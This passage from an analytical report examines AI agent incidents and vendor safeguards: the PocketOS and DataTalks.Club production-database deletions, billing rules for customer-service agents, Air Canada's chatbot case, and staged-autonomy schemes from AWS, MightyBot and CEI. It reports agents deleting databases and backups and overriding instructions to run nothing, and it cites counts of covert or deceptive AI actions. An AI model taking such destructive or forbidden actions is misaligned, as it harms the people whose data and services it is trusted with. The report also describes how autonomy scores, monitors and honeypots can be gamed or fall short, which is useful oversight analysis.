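Cursor was more candid in its documentation than Crane suggests. He quotes a promise of "Destructive Guardrails", but the phrase does not appear on Cursor's *Agent Security* page, which warns that the list of pre-approved commands is not a security control and advises against the setting that runs everything without asking. Cursor is more confident in its promotional writing. *Hooks for security and platform teams*, by Feldstein, Scherr and McPeak, advertises hooks (scripts that can inspect or block an agent's action) and names a partner whose product detects and prevents dangerous tool calls. A hook could have blocked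 the PocketOS command, but only if someone had installed one that covered deletions at Railway.

Crane's best evidence against Cursor is an earlier case in which, he writes, an agent deleted files and ended running processes after the user told it to run nothing. In December 2025, by his account, a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to stop the agent from acting until the user approves a plan. Cursor itself was meant to enforce that control, so the customer could not have prevented the failure with better settings.

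Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented publicly when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery. Crane had stressed that he was using the best model on sale, to preempt the argument that he should have bought a better one. Chandler notes that Claude Opus 4.6 was replaced as Anthropic's flagship in mid-April, but a slightly newer model would have had the same token and API.

The evidence supports a narrower charge than Crane's. Replit, Cursor and Railway all had some working safeguards, including the rollback that restored Lemkin's data and the backups that restored Crane's. The companies' claims misled customers mainly about what those safeguards covered. Railway, for example, had designed its protection for people clicking through a dashboard, but agents tend to use the API.

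### What the companies changed after PocketOS

Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API within days, and also delayed the deletion of backups. The change appears to have lasted. In August 2026 a customer complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that Railway's API reported a successful deletion but the volume was still there. Railway explained that the volume was still in the 48-hour window.

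Railway's article about the incident nevertheless contains a new claim of the kind Crane objected to. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's connection for agents offers only predefined tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue." A fixed set of tools limits what an agent can do, and customers can restrict the connection to chosen projects. But an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, which is close to what happened to PocketOS.

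About a month after the deletion, Cursor released *Auto-review Run Mode*, which it presents as a way for the agent to work longer with fewer approval prompts. Pre-approved commands run immediately, and some others run in a sandbox, an isolated space that limits the damage they can do. An AI classifier screens the rest, much as in Claude Code's auto mode, and can prompt the user for approval. Cursor has not linked the change to PocketOS. The new mode might have stopped the deletion if the classifier had flagged the command as dangerous, but not if PocketOS had pre-approved *curl*, the common program that sent the deletion request.

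By August, Auto-review was the default, according to that month's version of Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls*. A few paragraphs earlier, however, the same document still says that Cursor requires approval before any terminal command by default. The contradiction is probably an oversight, but a manager who read only the earlier paragraph would think that developers were approving every command.

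Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* calls Auto-review a "best-effort" guardrail and advises customers to combine it with firm controls such as approvals, hooks and sandboxing. It makes customers responsible for configuring those controls, and most of the tools for enforcing them across a company come only with the Enterprise plan. A firm the size of PocketOS is less likely to have that plan or an employee whose job is to configure the controls.

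### Similar deletions in 2026

In March 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who founded the online teaching site DataTalks.Club, described how Claude Code had deleted the site's production database. Chandler reports that the agent had created duplicate resources by mistake and was trying to remove them. It was using Terraform, which creates and destroys cloud systems from written descriptions. Grigorev's new website shared its infrastructure with the live course platform. Amazon Web Services restored the data within 24 hours, after Grigorev paid for a higher level of support.

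Afterwards, Grigorev added backups in more places, daily tests that they can be restored, and deletion protection in Terraform and AWS. None of these measures changed the agent. Grigorev also admitted letting the agent make the final decision to destroy something, which had removed the last layer of safety.

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions an agent that responded to a warning about a database's structure by dropping 87 tables, and another that deleted a database on Amazon's cloud along with its snapshots. Madden calls these failures of tools rather than agents. Madden writes for Prisma, which sells database tools and so has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club cases mostly support it. In both, a change to the surrounding systems would have saved the data even with the same model.

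### What incident databases count

These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, but the customer who lost a volume on 13 April posted in a support forum, where few people outside Railway would have noticed. Cases become famous when the victim writes well, the agent produces a quotable apology or the loss is dramatic. A developer who restores a deleted database in ten minutes has little reason to tell anyone.

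Incident databases inherit this selection. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) groups three news reports about PocketOS into one incident. If another firm suffers a deletion with the same causes, harms and AI system, the database can add it as a "variant" of the existing entry instead of a new incident. This suits a catalogue of ways that AI can fail, but a hundred near-identical deletions could add only one incident to the total.

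Software classified the PocketOS entry as "lack of capability or robustness" and named AI as the main cause. Anyone counting incidents by cause would therefore attribute this one to the model, although the entry's description also mentions the broad token and Railway's later fixes.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies incidents from news sources. The AI-generated summary in its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports significant data loss but doesn't mention the recovery. It also lists real estate among the affected industries, presumably because PocketOS makes "rental" software. The OECD warns readers not to treat these entries as its official views.

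Larger counts have the same problem. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, identified 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. Chandler cites this as evidence that such behaviour is increasing. But the number of agents in use also grew over those months, so the count could have risen even if the rate per task fell.

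Calculating a failure rate requires a record of everything that agents did, including the uneventful work. Some companies now keep such records. In *13 million tool calls*, the software company Elastic describes using Cursor's hooks to log more than 13 million agent actions on over 1,100 machines since May. If none of these actions had destroyed a live database, and if they were independent, the statistical rule of three would give Elastic 95% confidence that the true rate was below about one in 4.3 million actions. A rate just under that limit would still produce about three deleted databases in the next 13 million actions.

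## Customer service agents paid by the resolved case

A company can count a customer service agent's mistake as a success, because a customer who leaves with a wrong answer looks much like one who leaves with a right one. Such a mistake can therefore go unnoticed for longer than the loss of a live database, which a company usually discovers within hours. This uncertainty matters more when the vendor charges for each resolved case, because the contract then needs a rule for whether a case counts as resolved when the customer leaves without saying whether the answer helped.

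Such pricing is spreading. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 23% of AI builders used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier. Two well-known products sold this way are Fin, from the company formerly called Intercom, and part of Agentforce, from the business software company Salesforce. Salesforce (2026) announced in June that it would buy Fin for about $3.6 billion. It completed the purchase on September 10 and now sells both products.

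### How Fin and Agentforce charge

Fin costs $0.99 per "outcome", on top of a $49 monthly plan that includes the first 50, according to Fin's pricing terms.

Salesforce has changed its prices more often. It first charged $2 for each Agentforce conversation. In May 2025 it introduced Flex Credits, which priced an ordinary action, such as looking up an order, at $0.10 (Salesforce, 2025). Buyers could also pay a monthly fee per employee, which Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists at $125 for the main add-ons. In July 2026 Salesforce began selling a ready-made Help Agent for $2 per resolution. In September it announced Core, Advanced and Max editions, as クラウド Watch's *Salesforce、エンタープライズ向けAI「Agentforce」の新エディションを発表* (2026) reports. Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026) reported in October that Salesforce was selling Agentforce by the credit, conversation,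 user and resolution.

In its latest pricing change, Salesforce distinguishes two kinds of agent by how autonomous they are. According to LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026), the more autonomous kind will use up credits when it accesses Salesforce's systems through the company's MCP server, a gateway between AI agents and other software.

Each pricing model gives the vendor a different financial interest in agent autonomy. With a fee per employee, Salesforce loses revenue if agents let the buyer employ fewer people. With a fee per conversation, it earns the same whether the agent resolves the case or passes it to a person. A fee per action pays the vendor for each action the agent takes, even in cases the agent fails to solve. The vendor loses revenue from a handoff only when it charges per resolution.

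For simple work, the resolution fee is also far higher than the charge per action. In Salesforce's own example, a customer's question about where an order is triggers two actions, which cost $0.20 in total, but the same question costs $2 if the Help Agent resolves it. In return, the buyer pays nothing when the agent fails and nothing extra for the data queries along the way. Mansfield, who advises software buyers, notes that the minimum purchase is 1,000 resolutions and recommends treating the $2 as a starting point for negotiation.

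Pricing also affects how much it costs to test an agent before release. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) sets no charge for Help Agent resolutions in a test environment, while ordinary actions there cost 80% of the live price. A firm running 30,000 test cases of two actions each would pay $4,800 in credits under the older per-action pricing and no resolution charges under the newer per-resolution pricing.

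### When the customer simply leaves

Salesforce promised in its press release launching the Help Agent that if a customer "walks away unhappy, there is no charge". The actual rule is narrower. *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives the formal definition, which Martin obtained from Prasad Raje, who runs the product. A session counts as resolved if it has at least two turns of messages, the user's final feedback is not explicitly negative, and the user either doesn't escalate to a person or gives explicitly positive feedback. Salesforce charges the $2 after two hours of silence in a chat, or ten minutes on the phone. When Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce can't see why people leave or what they do next.

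Fin also counts a case as resolved, and charges for it, if the customer receives an answer and asks for nothing more within 24 hours. Its terms explicitly include customers who leave frustrated. Fin removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, and it charges nothing if its own last message was a clarifying question. *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a marketing article from Stripe, which handles Fin's billing, says Fin charges only when a customer confirms that the answer worked, so buyers who relied on it would underestimate their bills.

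Zendesk, a competitor, has used a stricter definition of a resolved case since May 2026. After 72 hours without a reply, it uses an AI model to assess from the conversation whether the agent met the customer's request. If the assessment is negative, the case doesn't count against the buyer's prepaid allowance, according to Zendesk. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes a similar rule, which requires a complete answer and approval from an AI judge.

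| Product | Price | Customer leaves silently after an answer | Agent passes the case to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 per outcome | Charge after 24 hours | Charge if the buyer built the handoff into a procedure |
| Agentforce Help Agent | $2 per resolution | Charge after 2 hours (10 minutes by phone) if there were at least two turns | No charge unless the user's feedback is positive |
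| Zendesk | Depends on tier | Counts only if an AI check finds the request resolved | No charge |

Under Fin's rule on handoffs, Intercom still earns its fee when a buyer adds a planned approval gate. The kitchen-equipment firm could have Fin collect the order number, check the returns policy and pass any refund above $500 to a supervisor, and Intercom would charge $0.99 for this. *Resolution-based pricing, explained*, an article by Intercom's competitor My AskAI, criticises Intercom for adding such handoffs to its billable outcomes in late 2025, because the buyer pays for more events. That is a fair complaint about cost, but Zendesk's stricter definition gives it more reason to discourage gates, because it gets nothing if its agent identifies the customer, gathers the facts and then hands over.

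### What 10,000 contacts are worth

Suppose a company receives 10,000 customer contacts a month and the share its AI agent handles without a person rises from 50% to 70%. Employees then handle 2,000 fewer cases a month. Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution* puts the cost of a human resolution at roughly $10 to $15. At $10, the company saves $20,000 a month in labour, minus any increase in the vendor's fees.

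| Pricing | Vendor's revenue at 50% | Vendor's revenue at 70% | Buyer's net gain from the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin, $0.99 per outcome | $4,950 | $6,930 | $18,020 |
| Agentforce, $2 per resolution | $10,000 | $14,000 | $16,000 |
| Agentforce, $2 per conversation | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Agentforce, $0.10 per action, two actions per contact | $2,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |

The resolution fee gives the vendor a financial stake in the rise, which the other pricing schemes do not. But the buyer's stake is about nine times as large as Fin's and four times as large as Salesforce's, so saving wages is a stronger incentive to reduce handoffs than the pricing is. Salesforce uses those savings to sell its product. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* describes the company's idea as showing a return by comparing the cost of digital and human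 labour. The pricing may still have a large influence because vendors design the agents and define success.

If 5% of the 2,000 added resolutions were wrong and those 100 customers said nothing, Fin would still collect $99 for them and Salesforce $200. If all 100 simply got in touch again and an employee fixed each problem for $10, the buyer would lose $1,000 of its gain. At that error rate, the buyer would lose the whole gain if the average wrong answer cost it about $180 with Fin or $160 with Salesforce, counting repeat work, compensation and lost business. A single $20,000 refund to an impostor would exceed the month's gain with either vendor. Employees make mistakes too, so only errors beyond those they would have made should count against the agent.

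The vendor risks much less. Even if all 100 customers returned to their conversations and Fin cancelled every charge, it would lose only 5% of its added revenue. Payment by result saves the buyer from paying for an agent that achieves nothing, but gives very little protection against one that does harm.

### When payment by result improves the agent

The same fee gives the vendor a reason to make the agent better. A vendor paid per resolution, unlike one paid per conversation, earns more when its agent learns to solve harder problems. It also bears the cost of failed attempts. According to Rike and Buchanan, Intercom expected each Fin resolution to cost it $1.21 when it set the price at $0.99. Intercom lost money at first and later reached what its chief executive calls software-level margins. With an expected loss of 22 cents per resolution, it had to make the agent cheaper to run before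 it could profit from wider use.

How much the fee rewards quality depends on how the vendor defines a resolution. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 customers leave silently after a useless answer. Fin collects $297 for them, and would collect the same amount if it improved the agent so that all 300 got what they needed. Fin therefore earns more by turning handoffs into resolutions, but gains nothing immediately by fixing failures that customers don't report. Under a rule like Zendesk's, if a check caught 240 of the 300 failures, the vendor would be paid for only 60 of these cases and would earn 240 more fees by fixing the agent.

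The check is based on the text of the conversation, which shows whether the agent addressed the question but not necessarily whether the answer was true. Zendesk supplies both the agent and the check, and earns more when the check is lenient. A buyer could test the check by phoning a random sample of customers who went silent, which would also show how many of Fin's assumed resolutions were real.

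Zendesk expanded its use of this model in November 2026, when it announced plans that charge for outcomes and include unlimited employee accounts, according to its press release. A buyer on such a plan would not pay Zendesk more for keeping extra employees on its service desk, though it would still pay their wages.

### Resolution rates as advertising

Vendors also use resolution rates to sell their agents, and small wording changes can make a rate sound stronger. When Salesforce agreed to buy Fin, it mentioned "examples of AI agents resolving on average 76% of support volume". By September, it was crediting Fin with "an industry-leading average resolution rate of 76%". The later wording sounds as if it covers all buyers, although the examples may have come from the most successful ones.

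Salesforce also advertises that Agentforce has handled 4.3 million inquiries on Salesforce's own help site and resolved 70% of them. In an article about its support metrics, Salesforce defines a resolution as an interaction that ended without a handoff to a person. It counts customers as having abandoned a session only if they leave before asking a question, so someone who asks one, reads a useless answer and gives up counts as resolved. Salesforce separately tracks how many customers confirm that the agent solved their problem. That would be a better figure to advertise, although it would miss satisfied customers who don't reply.

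The published rate has also gone down. In February 2025 Salesforce reported that Agentforce resolved 84% of conversations on the same site and that only 2% of requests needed a person. Customers may have since brought the agent harder questions, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean it got worse. But if Salesforce had counted every conversation without a handoff as resolved in 2025, the rate should have been close to 98%. The two figures therefore probably define "resolved" differently, and a buyer can't use them to judge progress.

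### Air Canada and the price of a wrong answer

Under most of these billing rules, a wrong answer from Air Canada's website chatbot would probably count as a resolution. In 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

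In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page on the site. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

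The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot predated the current generation of agents. But the reasoning applies easily to these agents, because an agent that can change a booking is no more separate from the airline than a chatbot that answers questions.

A company can be fully liable for its agent's mistakes and still pay only a small share of the losses. Moffatt won compensation by keeping a screenshot and bringing a case over a few hundred dollars, which most people wouldn't do. If each of the 100 wrong resolutions in the earlier example costs a customer what Moffatt lost, about US$480, and ten of those customers win the same award, the company pays about $6,000. It is still $12,000 ahead on its move from 50% to 70% with Fin, while the other ninety customers lose about $43,000 in total.

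An AI check on the conversation might not have helped Moffatt, because the chatbot's reply was clear and complete, and the airline refused the claim only later. To catch the error, the check would have had to compare the reply with the airline's policy.

### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in February 2024 that its assistant, built with OpenAI, was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant handled two-thirds of customer service chats and that Klarna expected it to improve profit by $40 million that year. The average chat took two minutes, down from eleven, and repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. The fall in repeat inquiries is the best evidence of quality among these figures, because a shorter chat can mean either a faster solution or a customer who gave up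 sooner.

After Klarna stopped hiring, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in December 2024 that the company had promised its remaining staff faster pay rises from the savings, and that they were "just rallying to deploy as much efficiency AI as they can" (Fortune, 2024). Rewarding savings is less wasteful than Amazon's rankings by token use. But savings appear as soon as staff stop answering chats, while a decline in service takes longer to show.

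In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. The company resumed recruiting people for customer service. An article reposted on the Nexa mailing list quotes him as saying it was critical to be clear to customers "that there will be always a human if you want."

Klarna reversed its plan to do without people and restored the customer's option to reach one, but the agent's workload still grew. CX Dive reports that on its third-quarter 2025 earnings call, Klarna said the agent was doing the work of more than 853 full-time employees and had saved $60 million. CX Dive compares the 853 with 700 at the beginning of that year, but Klarna was already using the figure of 700 in February 2024, so the 22% increase took about 21 months.

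### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, an automated agent that answers the phone. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union, the Finance Sector Union, took the matter to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones.

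The bank withdrew the cuts in August and apologised. It admitted that it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors and that the roles were not redundant. Employees could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave.

Both sides' claims about calls could have been true, because a bot can complete 2,000 calls a week while total demand rises by more than that, or while some of its callers ring back to reach a person. In the 10,000-contact example, the buyer saves $20,000 only if 2,000 fewer cases reach its employees. If half the customers whose cases the agent "resolved" contacted the company again and spoke to an employee, the labour saving would fall to $10,000. The bank could have seen this before it announced any cuts by counting the waiting calls, which required no special knowledge of AI.

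### Salesforce as its own customer

Salesforce has cut far more support jobs than either company. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast published around the start of September 2025 that it had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents meant it needed fewer people. Salesforce then explained that it had left some support vacancies unfilled and moved hundreds of employees to other departments. Fewer than 4,000 people therefore lost their jobs, though Salesforce did not say how many.

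By December, Salesforce executives were speaking more cautiously about AI agents. The Information reported that the company's trust in large language models, the kind of AI behind these agents, had declined over the previous year, and that Salesforce was relying more on fixed rules in Agentforce. At Vivint, a home security company, agents had sometimes failed to send customers a satisfaction survey despite clear instructions, so Vivint and Salesforce added fixed triggers to make sure the surveys went out. Salesforce had also introduced Agent Script, which lets a buyer specify steps that the agent must follow in order and leave other parts of the conversation to the model.

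This decision was separate from the job cuts, though news coverage sometimes presented it as regret over them. Salesforce took some decisions away from the model without returning them to employees. A fixed rule could enforce the equipment firm's $500 limit, but it would not stop the model from giving a false answer to a question the firm had left to it.

Salesforce has continued to expand the agent's role in 2026. Salesforce's *Help Agent* sets a target of resolving 80% of conversations on its help site by the end of the year, up from 70%. With 4.3 million inquiries, that increase would mean 430,000 more conversations that end without a person's involvement. Salesforce counts all of these as resolved, so it could reach the target without solving any more customers' problems. *Help Agent* also describes AI that tries to replace human connection as "not what we're building", a very different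 emphasis from Benioff's a year earlier.

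## Graduated autonomy as vendors sell it

Salesforce set a target for the share of Help Agent conversations that should end without human involvement. Other vendors promote staged autonomy, in which how much an agent may do is supposed to depend on its record. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has one of the most detailed schemes. It is good at limiting what an agent can access and at revoking authority, but it requires very little evidence before giving an agent more authority.

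### How an agent moves up and down

AWS observes in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* that most teams give an agent either full access, which is risky, or read-only access, which leaves most of its value unused. It proposes four tiers between these extremes and a score from 0 to 100 that determines an agent's tier.

The score covers the agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy, meaning whether tasks came out as expected, counts for 25%. Safety, consistency and compliance count for 20% each. Safety measures whether the agent respects its limits and keeps to its permitted tools, consistency measures whether it uses tools in its usual pattern, and compliance measures whether it reasons before acting and obeys its guardrails. Efficiency makes up the remaining 15%.

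| Tier | Score to enter | Score for demotion | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | None | None | Read and list only |
| T2, supervised | 46 | 41 | Write as well, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 76 | 71 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 96 | 91 | Everything, with audits only afterwards |

Every new agent starts in T1, however well it did in tests. To move up, it has to keep its score above the entry threshold for a whole window of 50 actions. The five-point gap between the entry and demotion thresholds stops an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth.

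The system demotes an agent immediately if the agent's safety score falls below a separate minimum, or if the system detects that someone has planted instructions in the material the agent reads. When the safety score falls below the minimum, the system also reinstalls the last version of the agent that passed its tests and alerts the operators. Operators can stop an agent completely within seconds. If one agent delegates a task to another, the lower of their two tiers applies, so an agent on probation can't get around its limits by using a more trusted one.

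AWS enforces the tiers outside the agent. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each request against the rules for the agent's tier and hides tools that aren't allowed at that tier. A forbidden request fails regardless of what the model has assumed. However, the gateway covers only the tools that connect through it. The PocketOS agent would have bypassed it because it sent its deletion command from a terminal.

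Any change to the agent's prompt, configuration or tools triggers new tests before release. The tests include attempts to plant instructions or extract data, and a single unauthorised tool call during these attempts blocks the new version. The rule is strict, but most of the companies in VentureBeat's survey that tested before release had seen an agent or AI feature pass its tests and then fail customers.

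The customer sets all the numbers. AWS offers its weights and tier boundaries as a "starting template" and doesn't explain why it chose 50 actions or a score of 96. A company in a hurry could lower the entry score for T4 to 80 and still say its agents earn their autonomy.

No type of action always requires human approval beforehand. AWS mentions refunds and account deletions as actions agents take, and an agent in T4 could do both with only an audit afterwards. The system records the state before each action, which helps with rollback but wouldn't recover a refund paid to an impostor.

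### What the score rewards

An agent can raise its score without becoming any safer. Suppose it scores 96 on accuracy, safety, consistency and compliance but only 60 on efficiency, because it often retries actions. Its total is 90.6, so it stays in T3. If it cuts the wasted retries and raises its efficiency to 100, its total rises to 96.6, which is enough for full access. It makes sense for a business to measure efficiency, but better efficiency is a strange reason to remove a reviewer.

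Consistency has a similar flaw, since an agent can be consistent while making the same mistake every week. The accuracy score depends on someone knowing the right outcome. Pre-release tests have known answers, but AWS does not say who supplies them for live work.

The separate minimum for safety is supposed to prevent strong results elsewhere from hiding a dangerous agent. AWS gives no value for it, though it may be the most important number in the design. Operators' rejections cap the safety score, so if they reject 30% of an agent's proposals, the score can't exceed 70. If they rejected 20%, an agent with a safety score of 80 and perfect scores on everything else would still reach 96 overall, enough to meet the entry score for T4 unless the customer had set the safety minimum above 80. The rejected proposals would probably lower the agent's accuracy too, but the published settings don't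 guarantee that.

The cap also depends on operators reading proposals before approving them. If they approve everything, the rejection rate is zero and the cap never applies. Reviewers as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment would help a bad agent move up. Once it reached T4, it would no longer submit proposals that reviewers could reject.

The published score also doesn't account for how much an error costs. A misdirected $20 refund and a misdirected $20,000 refund each count as one inaccurate action out of 50. AWS considers severity when it decides which actions to block or send for approval, but not when it calculates whether an agent qualifies for promotion.

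### What a clean record proves

The rule of three, which gave the limit on the failure rate in Elastic's logs, also shows how much a clean record is worth. If an agent fails on a share *p* of its actions, and the failures are independent, the chance of *n* clean actions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

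The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. An agent with a failure rate above 3/*n* would probably have failed at least once in *n* trials.

| Clean actions in a row | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time at 200 actions a day | Failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | A quarter of a day | 12 a day |
| 100 | 3% | Half a day | 6 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5 days | 3 every 5 days |
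| 30,000 | 0.01% | 150 days | 1 every 50 days |

AWS's window falls near the top of this table. Each score covers 50 actions, so 50 qualifying scores in a row cover 99 actions. Even if all 99 were perfect, the failure rate could be 3%. AWS sets no minimum time in any tier, although it describes its approach as promoting slowly. An agent takes several actions to process one refund, so a busy agent could go from probation to full access within a day.

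AWS head Matt Garman told a conference in December that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% would get through 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time, and that nobody would trust it with high-stakes work (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). But the same agent would have about a 91% chance of completing 99 actions without an error.

An agent in T1 can only read, so its record there shows little about whether it will write correctly in T2. There is better evidence for moving an agent from T2 to T3, because by then it has proposed some high-risk actions and a person has judged them.

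Confirming a much stricter limit, such as 1 error in 10,000 refunds, would take the equipment firm 30,000 refunds without an error, or 150 days. The vendor might replace the underlying model in that time, and the record would then describe a different agent. A single error would raise the requirement to about 47,000 refunds in total. Good agents would also often fail the trial. An agent that makes one error in 20,000 refunds is twice as reliable as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 without an error.

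### Why a live record proves less

The formula treats each action as a separate test, but failures tend to come in groups. If the refund agent misreads one restaurant's order format, it will misread every order from that restaurant. In the extreme case, all of a restaurant's refunds succeed or fail together, so 30,000 refunds from 300 restaurants amount to only 300 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.01% to 1%.

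The most expensive cases are rare, so an ordinary record contains few of them. If one refund in 1,000 exceeds $10,000, a trial of 30,000 refunds will include about 30 that large. Even if the agent handles all 30 correctly, its failure rate on large refunds could still be nearly 10%, however good its overall record.

Conditions change after the trial too. The firm may add a payment provider, or restaurants may start returning a new model of oven. Fraudsters can also respond to the agent's promotion. An impostor has less reason to try while an employee checks each refund, so the trial could show fewer attacks than the agent will face once those checks stop.

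Finally, the record contains only errors that somebody noticed. If reviewers catch 15% of bad refunds, 30,000 reviews that find none support an upper limit on the error rate of about 1 in 1,500, instead of 1 in 10,000.

Tests aimed at a particular danger can produce evidence faster. AWS mixes a few artificial cases, which it calls honeypots, into the agent's live work and checks whether the agent uses the expected tools in the expected order. Suppose one refund request in 500 comes from an impostor, and the equipment firm stages 300 such requests. If the agent refuses them all, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar attempts would succeed. That implies fewer than one payment to an impostor in 50,000 requests. To show the same thing from ordinary traffic, the firm would need 150,000 requests without such a payment.

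Honeypots work only for dangers someone has thought of, and only if the fakes resemble real attempts. They are still the most promising source of evidence in AWS's design, and a company could require a set number of them before each promotion, though AWS doesn't include such a requirement.

### MightyBot's three stages

MightyBot sells agents to regulated businesses such as lenders. In its Audit stage, the agent processes every case and a person reviews every result. In Assist, the agent handles routine cases alone and sends exceptions to people. In Automate, it works from start to finish while people watch dashboards and check samples.

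MightyBot's *What Is Progressive Autonomy?* calls progressive autonomy "the change management framework that makes enterprise AI adoption predictable, measurable, and reversible." Change management means getting an organisation to accept a new way of working, so MightyBot is openly presenting the stages partly as a way to persuade staff and compliance officers to accept automation. The company also insists that promotion follows the data and is "not a committee decision."

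In MightyBot's example, an agent can move to Assist once it has extracted data with more than 98% accuracy over 1,000 consecutive documents, reviewers override it less than 2% of the time, and it has made no critical errors for 30 days. MightyBot says a person makes 40 decisions a day and an agent makes 4,000. At that speed, an agent would process 1,000 documents in six hours, and a 2% error rate would mean 80 mistakes a day.

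The ban on critical errors is far more demanding. Thirty days at 4,000 decisions a day is 120,000 decisions, and a clean record would put the critical error rate below 1 in 40,000. Staffing the checks would be difficult, because reviewing every decision would occupy 100 people if checking took as long as deciding. A company with fewer reviewers would have to check faster, and if they caught only 15% of critical errors, a clean record would only put the rate below 1 in 6,000. That is still a much better standard than AWS's, at least for a business at this volume.

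MightyBot's *Progressive Autonomy* says the Audit stage usually lasts two to four weeks, which is too short to meet the example's requirement of 30 days without a critical error. It also says most organisations begin selective automation within 60 to 90 days. Buyers who hear that schedule before they have any data may treat it as a deadline. The page also invites them to "start with zero risk", but a reviewer can approve a bad decision even in the Audit stage.

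MightyBot's main case is Built Technologies, which uses MightyBot's agent to check draws, the payments construction lenders make to builders as work progresses. MightyBot reports accuracy above 99% across more than 1,000 draws, and overrides below 1% within the first month. Built then let the agent handle routine draws alone. Processing time fell by 95%, and the number of risk issues detected rose by 400%.

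MightyBot says human analysts had missed the extra issues. If so, the analysts had been finding about one issue in five, and their judgement was also the standard for the agent's accuracy. A low override rate from reviewers who miss most problems is weak evidence that the agent is accurate. Many of the extra issues may instead have been false alarms, a possibility MightyBot does not discuss. MightyBot's sales page lists the 95% saving under Automate, but according to its longer account, Built's routine draws had moved only to Assist.

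### CEI's five levels

CEI's *From A0 to A4* is more a way to classify agents by autonomy than a way to test them. An A0 agent only advises, and an A1 agent prepares an action and waits for approval. An A2 agent acts alone within a narrow scope, such as routing support tickets. An A3 agent makes decisions under company policies and hands over to a person when a risk trigger fires. A4 is for rare, high-stakes systems, such as those that run critical infrastructure.

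CEI recommends that a company assign every agent an autonomy level before deployment and attach a fixed set of controls to each level. This helps companies that can't audit everything their agents do, because a manager would at least know that every A2 agent has a list of approved tools.

CEI says agents should move up only when "evidence—not enthusiasm" supports it, but doesn't say how much evidence or what kind. Independent audits and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe for a particular use) appear only at A4. CEI puts payment validation at A3, so an agent could gain authority over payments without anyone outside the team judging its record. CEI advertises the framework as a way to get "both speed and safety", and warns against restricting agents too much as well as too little.

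### Five questions for a staged scheme

The answers below describe what each company has published. A customer could add stricter rules to any of the three schemes.

| Question | AWS | MightyBot | CEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a numerical threshold for promotion? | Yes, a score over 50 actions | Yes, as an example, for the move to Assist | No |
| Does the bar rise with the severity of a possible error? | No, though high-risk actions need approval in T2 | Partly: no critical errors for 30 days | No number, but more controls at higher levels |
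| Does someone independent judge the evidence? | No | No | Only at A4 |
| Does a model change trigger a retest? | Partly: changes to prompt, configuration or tools do | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Is demotion automatic? | Yes | Yes, more cases go to people if accuracy drops | No, but A3 agents escalate risky cases and have a kill switch |

AWS only partly addresses model changes, because its list of changes that trigger tests doesn't include them. A customer who switches models would normally edit the configuration, which triggers the tests. But if the supplier updates the model without changing its name, nothing in the customer's configuration changes to trigger them. AWS itself warns that a model update can make an agent that was accurate on Monday unreliable on Tuesday. AWS also doesn't say that an updated agent returns to T1, so a new version may keep the old one's authority.

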